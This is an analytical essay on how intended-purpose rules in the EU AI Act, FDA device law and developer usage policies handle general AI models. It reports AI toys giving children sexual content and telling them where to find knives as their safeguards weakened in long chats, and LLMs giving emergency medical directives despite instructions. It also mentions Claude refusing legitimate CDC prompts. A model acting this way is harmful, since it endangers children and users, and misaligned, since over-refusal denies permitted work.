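Out-of-domain answers matter more when the user is a small child. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of toys that talk to children through commercial language models. The group bought four toys and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. One of the three was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and the owner could switch it to other models.

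When testers raised a mature topic early in a conversation, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It also told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, its safeguards largely failed. It discussed sexually explicit subjects in detail and brought up some the testers hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

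The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, kept to its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so a conversation couldn't drift towards a forbidden subject. This made the robot less engaging but easier to contain. Even so, with the user's age set to five, it told a tester where to look for matches.

Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way their testers did. A four-year-old could easily ask where the knives are, however. The researchers also note that the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. Their results show what Kumma could do, but not how often it would do it with a child at home.

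OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models. It told PIRG that its policies require those companies to keep minors safe, that it gives them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. PIRG couldn't establish whether toy makers were required to use the tools or whether they used them.

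After PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said its rules apply to every developer and that it monitors and enforces them. But it acted only after PIRG had bought the bear and talked to it, so OpenAI had apparently either missed the problem or noticed it and not acted.

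The National (2025) reports that FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, ran an internal safety audit and then changed the bear. The news agency AFP found that FoloToy's website now listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension had cut the toy off from OpenAI's models, but FoloToy could buy a replacement elsewhere. Harding reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025) that Kumma was back on sale by December 12 and that PIRG's retest no longer found the earlier faults.

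The improvement lasted into 2026, when PIRG tested seven toys and Kumma cut off unsuitable conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The retests show that a small company can contain a general model much better than FoloToy first did, though FoloToy had changed both the bear's safeguards and its model supplier, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

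Other toy makers have not managed this. Alilo's talking bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review. A panda from GoLabs gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged.

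Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that reviews media and technology for families, found that 27% of outputs in its tests of AI toys were unsuitable for children, although every product had safeguards. Testers probably ask harder questions than most children do, so the share in ordinary play may be lower.

On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. The coalition had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age range as 16 to 18. An assessor who relied on the listed age range would evaluate the toy as a product for teenagers.

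## The EU AI Act and the intended purpose of general-purpose systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's risk class depends mainly on what its provider presents it as being for. Regulators who enforce the Act will therefore often have to deal with conflicting descriptions, like the two age ranges in those toy listings.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the top level, such as social scoring. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. Companies may sell these if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Systems in the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI falls into the last level and faces no new rules.

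### Classes that depend on use

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is through product safety law, which covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. (Medical device law, one of the laws concerned, similarly relies on the maker's stated purpose.) The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

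Annex III is a list of uses, so it doesn't cover harm from unlisted ones. Advice about wiring a lamp or driving with soft brakes belongs to none of its eight areas. The lamp shop's chatbot would stay out of the high-risk class even if the shop advertised wiring advice, although a wrong answer could kill someone. A tool that ranked applicants for a weekend job at the same shop would be high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it every year, but at any time a system's class is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do.

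### Why general models got rules of their own

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act based the risk classes on each system's purpose. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during the negotiations. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount, in a collection on legal definitions of AI, that policymakers then had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for systems with narrow ones. The European Parliament wanted the developers of all general-purpose models to make public disclosures, whatever their risk category. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred a voluntary code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final text has such tiers.

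Use-based rules are poorly suited to general models because the rules need a use to start from. If a general model has no purpose of its own, it never enters the high-risk class, and nobody has to examine it until a customer builds something with it. If its purpose is everything it can do, it is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. Its provider would then have to show, with a separate test for each use, that it marks exams fairly, scores credit accurately and assesses asylum claims reliably, even if nearly all its users want recipes and help with emails.

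The negotiators avoided part of this problem by adding a second set of rules for the model itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability.

| | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the duties | Intended purpose | Capability, with training compute as the main indicator |
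| Stricter tier | High-risk systems | Models with "systemic risk" |
| Main duties in that tier | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Effect of limiting the use to questions about orders | Can lower the class | None |

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, pass relevant information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

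The Commission uses the number of calculations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a stand-in for capability. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore cross the lower threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters would cross the upper threshold on the same data. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

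None of this changes when a customer confines the model to one job. A developer that makes a smaller model by compressing a large one, or by training it on the large one's outputs, still has to count the computing power that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, no matter how much computing power its training took.

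### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertisements and other sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. An organization that uses the system in its work is a *deployer*.

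Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour could lead to. This is the Act's closest concept to out-of-domain use. Article 9 requires providers to consider such misuse in their risk management, but it applies only to high-risk systems. If a provider's stated purpose keeps a system out of that class, Article 9 does not require the provider to consider how else people will use it.

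### The exemption for narrow tasks

A use on the Annex III list doesn't always make a system high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can claim an exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains. The examples here come from recruitment:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It puts CVs into a standard format or finds duplicates |
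| It improves the result of work that a human has finished | It flags contradictions in a recruiter's completed report |
| It detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them | It shows where one recruiter departed from the usual practice |
| It prepares for an assessment | It indexes applications so that a recruiter can search them |

The exemption doesn't cover software that evaluates people. Ranking applicants or labelling their answers "useful" and "less useful", for example, is more than a procedural task. The exemption also excludes profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Commission would assess linked tools together, so a company can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a screening system into parts that look harmless on their own. Human involvement doesn't change the class either, though it can support the argument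 that a tool's role is only preparatory.

Article 6(3) in effect gives providers credit for narrowing a system's function, much as a drone operator gets credit for flying at quiet hours, but it requires less evidence. The provider assesses the system, documents the assessment, registers the system in an EU database and gives authorities the documentation on request. This works reasonably well for a program that can only reformat CVs, but a general chatbot instructed to reformat CVs can still answer a recruiter who asks which candidate is best. The conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do, and Lei and colleagues' tests show how far a chatbot can depart from that.

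### When the customer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission, Article 25(1) gives a distributor, deployer or other third party a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so. The third case explicitly includes general-purpose systems and requires no technical work. An employer could take on these duties by pasting CVs into an office chatbot and asking for a shortlist.

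This puts the duties on the party that chose the risky use and often knows the most about it. The employer knows the job, the applicants and what happens to those it rejects. But it knows very little about how the model works and may not realize that a new prompt has changed its legal position.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, covers systems that have several purposes or none in particular. An authority would determine such a system's intended purpose from its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where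 the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Under paragraph 12, "merely asserting" in the terms of service that customers may not use the system for hiring isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls paragraph 12 of the guidelines effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm starts from the view that the user decides what a general tool is for and should therefore carry the burden. That view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which ties the purpose to the provider's own materials, though Article 25 often puts the burden on the user anyway. Freshfields reads paragraph 12 more mildly, writing that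 a general system's purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, whereas the Commission wrote "will be deemed".

A provider could argue in court that the Commission has stretched the definition of intended purpose. Article 3(13) places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but under paragraph 12 of the guidelines a foreseeable use becomes intended if the provider fails to exclude it. The Commission's best answer is probably that offering a system for any use is itself a statement of purpose, and that this purpose includes hiring. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

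Paragraph 12 tests how consistently the provider describes a limit and doesn't require evidence that the limit works, which matters more for the gap between assessed and actual risk. An official could apply most of this test without opening the chatbot. A provider that wrote "not for hiring decisions" in every document but installed no filter would have a good case for the lower class. A provider that built an excellent filter but kept advertising its assistant "for everything" might not, unless it could show that the filter made hiring uses infeasible. Consistent descriptions can be enough under paragraph 12, but they wouldn't be under the US military standard or the drone rules.

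There was no sign of a final version by late November 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), published by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Neither *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026), which summarises a meeting of national representatives on 18 November, nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a final text. Paragraph 12 therefore stands as the Commission drafted it in May. The year-end target could slip, because the draft provides for further consultation of the AI Board, which expects to meet next in early March.

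### One chatbot, three descriptions

Suppose a company sells an office chatbot built on another developer's general model. The software is the same in each row of this table, and only the seller's description of it changes. The last column shows what happens if an employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants.

| Seller's description | Class under the draft | Who has the provider's high-risk duties | Role of an employer that ranks applicants |
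|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant for any office task, without consistent limits | High-risk | The seller | Deployer |
| General assistant, with hiring decisions excluded in all materials | Not high-risk on account of hiring | Nobody, until a customer changes the purpose | Provider, under Article 25 |
| Tool for screening job applicants | High-risk | The seller | Deployer |

The developer of the underlying model keeps its separate model duties in all three cases.

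The third description is the simplest to classify. It is high-risk because screening applicants is on the Annex III list and the exemption for narrow tasks doesn't cover systems that rank people. The first is high-risk only because of paragraph 12. Without that paragraph, the seller could say it had never intended the chatbot for hiring, and an employer that used it that way would probably become the provider.

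Excluding hiring alone would not take the chatbot out of the high-risk class if the seller still presents it as good for everything else. Paragraph 12 would make it high-risk because of the other uses in Annex III, such as exam marking and credit scoring. To leave the class, the seller would have to exclude every use on that list as consistently as it excludes hiring.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 employers use the chatbot, and 50 of them rank applicants with it. The seller then rules out all Annex III uses in its materials, and 20 of the 50 read the new terms and stop. The system is no longer classified as high-risk, but the number of employers ranking applicants with it falls by only 40%, from 50 to 30.

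The change also moves duties from one seller, which had to manage the risks of ranking people by machine, to 30 employers. Each employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and most of them probably don't know it. They would need technical information that only the seller or the model's developer has. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share such information, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The sentence that lowers the system's risk class can therefore leave the seller's customers without the documents they need. A filter that blocked requests to rank CVs would protect applicants much better than that sentence does.

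### Objections to the scheme

DLA Piper warns that paragraph 12 may set a high bar for companies that sell general assistants, because many explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The complaint is weak for those companies. One that earns money from recruiters, for example, can accept the duties that come with recruitment or stop advertising to recruiters. The complaint is stronger for a provider that has never mentioned hiring but would have to go through its manuals, contracts and sales slides to rule out uses it never promoted.

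Lenhart and colleagues raise the related concern that a model's provider may be unable to predict every high-risk context, and might have to tune a different model for each one it did predict, so the models would no longer be general-purpose. Annex III makes prediction easier because the provider can go through its list of eight areas and accept or exclude each use. It is much harder to produce separate evidence for each use the provider accepts.

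Small organizations worry instead about becoming providers by accident. Lenhart and colleagues cite an example from Boine and Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher uses a language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have to do the risk management and paperwork required of a high-risk provider. The draft guidelines help a little, since Freshfields reports that only evaluations leading to a grade or qualification are typically high-risk, so comments on a practice essay would usually fall outside. Paragraph 12 may help more. If the chatbot's provider marketed it for everything, it is already high-risk, so the provider already has the duties and the school is only a deployer. This rule would protect many of the smaller customers of general assistants, although the companies selling those assistants have the most reason to oppose it.

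Advocates of strict regulation would put more of the burden on developers, because developers know most about why their models behave as they do. They also object that too much depends on what companies report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organizations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties for models depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The rules for systems have the same weakness, since each provider classifies its own product and national authorities supervise. Authorities can easily compare a brochure with the terms of service, but they would need usage records to learn how many customers rank applicants with an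 assistant whose terms exclude that use.

Lenhart and colleagues report that scholars also criticise the computing threshold, arguing that misinformation, bias and privacy violations occur in general models of every size, and that better data or design can make a model more capable without more computing power. A developer might even keep a model's training just below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses these objections. The threshold is also practical because developers know how much computing power they used, while nobody can yet measure generality directly. But an authority can't use it to determine whether a model will rank a job applicant fairly, so the rules for systems have to cover that.

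### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which became applicable on 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown (2026), delayed the high-risk rules. The start date for Annex III uses, including hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU produced the detailed guidance industry had wanted in the same week that it moved the deadlines.

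The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Providers that follow official European standards can be legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the European Parliament briefing records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore already has duties under the Act, while a company that sells the same model to recruiters as a screening tool doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

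## Medical advice from chatbots that are not sold as medical devices

Medical device law relied on the maker's stated purpose long before the EU AI Act did. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease. A chatbot that answers questions about chest pain can therefore fall outside device law if its maker doesn't offer it for any of these purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then doesn't review it as a device, even if many people ask it for medical advice.

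### Intended use and the four categories

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) defines intended use as the maker's "objective intent", as shown in the specifications, instructions and other information the maker provides. It sorts medical software into four categories by two factors in the intended-use statement.

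One factor is the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if a good diagnosis matters mainly for avoiding unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or irreversible long-term effects. Anything milder is non-serious. The other factor is what the software's output does. It can treat or diagnose, which leads to action soon. It can also "drive" care by guiding the next test or treatment, or "inform" care by setting out options.

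| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. The categories don't set legal requirements by themselves, since each country has its own risk classes, but the FDA refers developers to them.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that comments on photographs of skin. The software is the same in every row of this table:

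| Intended-use statement | Condition | Role of the output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a doctor whether a mole is malignant | Critical | Diagnose | IV |
| Tracks a mole's growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses to diagnose it | Critical | Drive | III |
| Lists treatment options for a patient with diagnosed melanoma | Critical | Inform | II |
| Lists options for managing mild acne | Non-serious | Inform | I |
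| Describes photographs, with no medical purpose | – | – | None |

The first two rows follow IMDRF's examples. The company can move its chatbot from category IV to III by editing the sentence that describes its use. The lower category may be partly justified, because a doctor who also has a biopsy result can catch a mistake that would otherwise go straight into a treatment decision. But that depends on doctors using the chatbot as the sentence describes.

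IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the scheme, treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. For example, cancer patients who use pain-relief software alongside prescribed painkillers still have the painkillers if the software fails. Arthritis patients who use it because they can't take other pain relief would have no alternative, so the risk could be higher. In another example, software shows trends from a heart monitor either to patients alone or to patients and their doctors. A doctor can interpret the data better, but the software then has to be understandable to two very different groups, and IMDRF warns that adding a trained user doesn't always reduce the hazards.

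Under the 2014 scheme, software for several conditions takes the highest category that any of them would give it. A serious condition counts as critical if members of the public use the software without specialist support. If a company offered the public a chatbot for diagnosing whatever they describe, the chatbot would therefore be in category IV, but it would have no category if the company offered it for no medical purpose. The supplement advises makers to avoid "excessively general and/or open-ended language" in their statements, but a company that makes no medical claim doesn't write such a statement.

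Even a well-defined product can be hard to classify. IMDRF puts software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for people with diabetes in category II, reasoning that the condition isn't normally time-critical. FDA's current guidance on software that helps with medical decisions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes the same product in almost the same words but concludes that it supports time-critical decisions. That reading would point towards "critical" and category III.

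### Decision support that the FDA leaves unregulated

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
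3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The skin chatbot fails the first criterion whenever it analyses a photograph for a medical purpose, even an ordinary phone snapshot. A chatbot that handles only text could end up on either side of the line:

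| How the maker describes one text chatbot | Status in US law, as the FDA reads it |
|---|---|
| General assistant with no medical purpose | Not a device |
| Helps patients work out what their symptoms mean | Device |
| Gives doctors treatment options and the evidence for them, in non-urgent cases | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| Tells doctors what to do in an emergency | Device |

The FDA has policies of not enforcing its rules for some low-risk software that counts as a medical device. It is strict about software used in emergencies because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor in a hurry has no time to check the software's reasoning, so the FDA considers the fourth criterion unmet.

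A medical assistant built on a general model seems to belong in the third row, but the fourth criterion is hard to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and what the validation studies found. Many generative AI products run on another company's general model, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the companies that supply these models vary in how much they disclose. A product's developer may therefore lack some of the recommended information, although the FDA accepts other ways of meeting the criterion.

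The FDA's current guidance is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list. The agency now says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go without review, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The paper also notes that the FDA doesn't say where the cutoff lies between those two time frames. The agency can also start enforcing the rules later, because it hasn't said that such software meets all the criteria.

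### Wellness products

The FDA revised its policy on general wellness products on the same day, January 6, 2026, again without first asking for public comment. Wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without breaking the skin may now count as wellness products if their makers intend the readings solely for wellness. The maker can't claim that the product diagnoses or treats disease, or offer it as a substitute for an authorized device. The FDA had previously told WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, in a warning letter that estimating blood pressure was inherently medical, and the new policy reversed that position.

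The conditions also cover what the product does, since a wellness product may not have "claims, functionality, or outputs" that guide specific clinical action. A fixed display of last week's sleep can easily meet that condition. A general chatbot that comments on the same data may meet it at first, then break it by answering a user who asks whether to change the dose of a blood pressure drug. To keep the product within the policy, the maker would need a filter or a model that reliably declines such questions.

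The policy can also make a product less helpful. The product is allowed to tell users that seeing a health professional could be useful, but not that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect people to find this confusing. A user who doesn't know why the advice appeared could reasonably ignore it.

### Two language models told to stay within the criteria

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general model from producing output of the kind the FDA regulates as a medical device. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, neither of which the FDA had authorized for medical decisions.

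Weissman describes the method in an interview in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers wrote messages from an imaginary clinician who described a case, asked for advice, and asked again as the patient's condition changed. The cases covered a broad range of clinical settings, including emergencies. The prompts drew on the FDA's guidance and gave the models either one or several examples of answers that would keep software unregulated. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran every combination five times and measured the share of answers that would subject the software to regulation.

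Both models gave device-like advice across the range of settings despite the examples, most often in emergencies. When the case suggested a cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter. Giving oxygen and placing a catheter are tasks for someone with training.

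"Device-like" is a legal description that applies whether or not the advice was right. Telling someone to call an ambulance for a cardiac arrest is correct, but it counts as device-like under the FDA's criteria because it is a directive in a time-critical situation. The study therefore measured how well the models kept to a boundary, much as OffTopicEval did with questions about astronomy, although some of the answers outside this boundary could save a life.

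The study used the FDA's earlier, stricter guidance. Some answers that it classed as device functions because they gave a single recommendation might no longer face enforcement. The result for emergencies would probably hold, since the FDA still counts time-critical advice as a device function.

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models. In OffTopicEval, the best closed models of 2025 followed written instructions much better than most open-weight models, so a current model might also do better on this test. Emergencies would still be hard, because developers also train models to be helpful, and a model that follows instructions meant to keep it unregulated, and so doesn't tell a patient to call an ambulance, puts that patient at risk.

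### Health questions and disclaimers

The four-country study of ChatGPT conversations found that people already use general chatbots for health. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses these models for health decisions, despite the models' disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions. Penn LDI describes the same pattern among health professionals. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, traces this to a gap in regulation, since device rules can exclude a model that was not designed for medical purposes or intended to replace clinical judgement.

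A disclaimer is less believable when the product has "health" in its name. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, is an unregulated medical device. They say that its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people to care, and that it has no real safeguards against the large-scale use likely to follow. They want the FDA to intervene.

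Their argument resembles paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines and has a similar weakness, because a likely use isn't automatically an intended one, and IMDRF's definition of intended use depends on what the maker says. But that definition covers all the information the maker provides, so a line in the terms of use has to be weighed against everything else the company publishes about the feature. If a company invites people to ask about their test results, a statement that the answers aren't medical advice shouldn't settle whether it intends a medical use.

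When the medical use of a chatbot is left unassessed, nobody outside the company has to see evidence that the answers are safe, even after an update. IMDRF expects the maker of medical software to assess the risk of each change and validate it before release, but a general chatbot's developer has no such duty under device law. Small changes can do damage that standard tests miss, as happened with the models that researchers trained to sound warm. A device maker that wanted a friendlier tone would have to check for such damage before releasing the change.

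### What blocking the answers would cost

Developers could respond by making general chatbots refuse health questions. That would bring actual use closer to the stated purpose, but it would also remove good advice. Many of the suggestions in Weissman's test matched what a bystander should do, including CPR for a cardiac arrest and naloxone to reverse an opioid overdose. A refusal in those cases could be worse than an imperfect answer. People also couldn't switch to an approved alternative because, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

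Whether blocking helps depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask about symptoms that need emergency care. The chatbot tells 9,000 of them to go to hospital and 1,000 to wait, and everyone follows its advice. If only 6,000 would have gone without it, blocking the question keeps 3,000 people from getting care. If 9,500 would have gone anyway, the same advice keeps 500 at home, and blocking the question would be safer. Neither the intended-use statement nor the category from I to IV includes how many people would have gone to hospital without the chatbot.

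Weissman suggests that regulators could treat advice for bystanders differently from advice for clinicians. A chatbot could then explain CPR to anyone but leave out advice about intravenous catheters. This limit would be narrower and more useful than "no medical advice", but the developer would have to test it, and a chatbot can't easily tell whether a user is a clinician or a bystander. Weissman also proposes either better methods for keeping a model to one approved use or a new route to approval for "generalized" decision support. Weissman thinks the new route would probably be easier, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

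### The FDA's plans for generative AI devices

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's outside advisers on digital health first met in 2024, to discuss how to oversee generative AI devices throughout their working life, and again in 2025, to discuss digital mental health devices. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices and asked for comments, but the paper doesn't change any policy.

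The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the framework outlines a way to rate risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea with refinements. This method suits a product with one job. For a chatbot that answers any question, the consequence of an error depends on whether the user has a cold or sepsis, so an assessor would have to rate each kind of question separately or give the whole product the rating of the riskiest kind.

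The FDA is also considering a competence test loosely modelled on how hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate clinicians, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. This is closer to Weissman's generalized approval than anything in the older rules. We license doctors without listing every patient they may see, and examiners can test only a few skills because people who have those skills usually have others too. That assumption is less reliable for a language model, because its scores on general tests can poorly predict its performance on a particular task. A competence test would need far more cases than a medical exam, and each would have to be repeated several times. The law firm Covington (2026) reads the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence for safety and effectiveness, so the new methods would presumably have to meet it.

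The comment period closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be held accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is fair when the model is faulty, since doctors have little means of testing it, but less so when a doctor uses a device on patients it was never meant for.

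None of this would apply to most of the health advice that chatbots give today. The law firm Katten notes that the paper defines a generative AI device as one that already meets the legal definition of a device. A company that built a careful health assistant and described it as one could face the competence test, even though a general chatbot could give the same patient the same answer, with a disclaimer, without facing any test.

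## Limits that frontier developers set by contract and by vetted access

A disclaimer on health advice doesn't limit what users can ask. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general models) set stricter limits for a few dangerous uses. They forbid those uses in contracts, check who is behind an account, and sometimes release a model only to approved organizations for approved work.

### Usage policies and the layers around them

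A *usage policy* is a list of things a customer agrees not to do with a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines its policy with training and live safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over military use of Claude, describes these layers and how they differ in Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies:

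| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will do | Shapes what the model will do |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | The standard list of banned uses | A shorter list, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |

The policy bans "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Unlike an operational design domain, a usage policy lists only what is excluded, so a customer can obey it and still use Claude for tasks that nobody has assessed. The policy is also only a written rule, the kind of measure that the US military's safety standard ranks lowest.

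Live safeguards are stronger, but a request that is dangerous from one person can be ordinary work for another. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Filtering messages alone can't establish whether the sender is a disease specialist, so the developer has to find that out some other way.

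### Vetted access for cyber defense

This problem is acute in cybersecurity. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both begin by asking where the flaw is. The lamp shop's filter can separate orders from wiring by topic, but filtering by topic can't separate defenders from attackers. Developers have therefore begun to decide access partly by who the user is.

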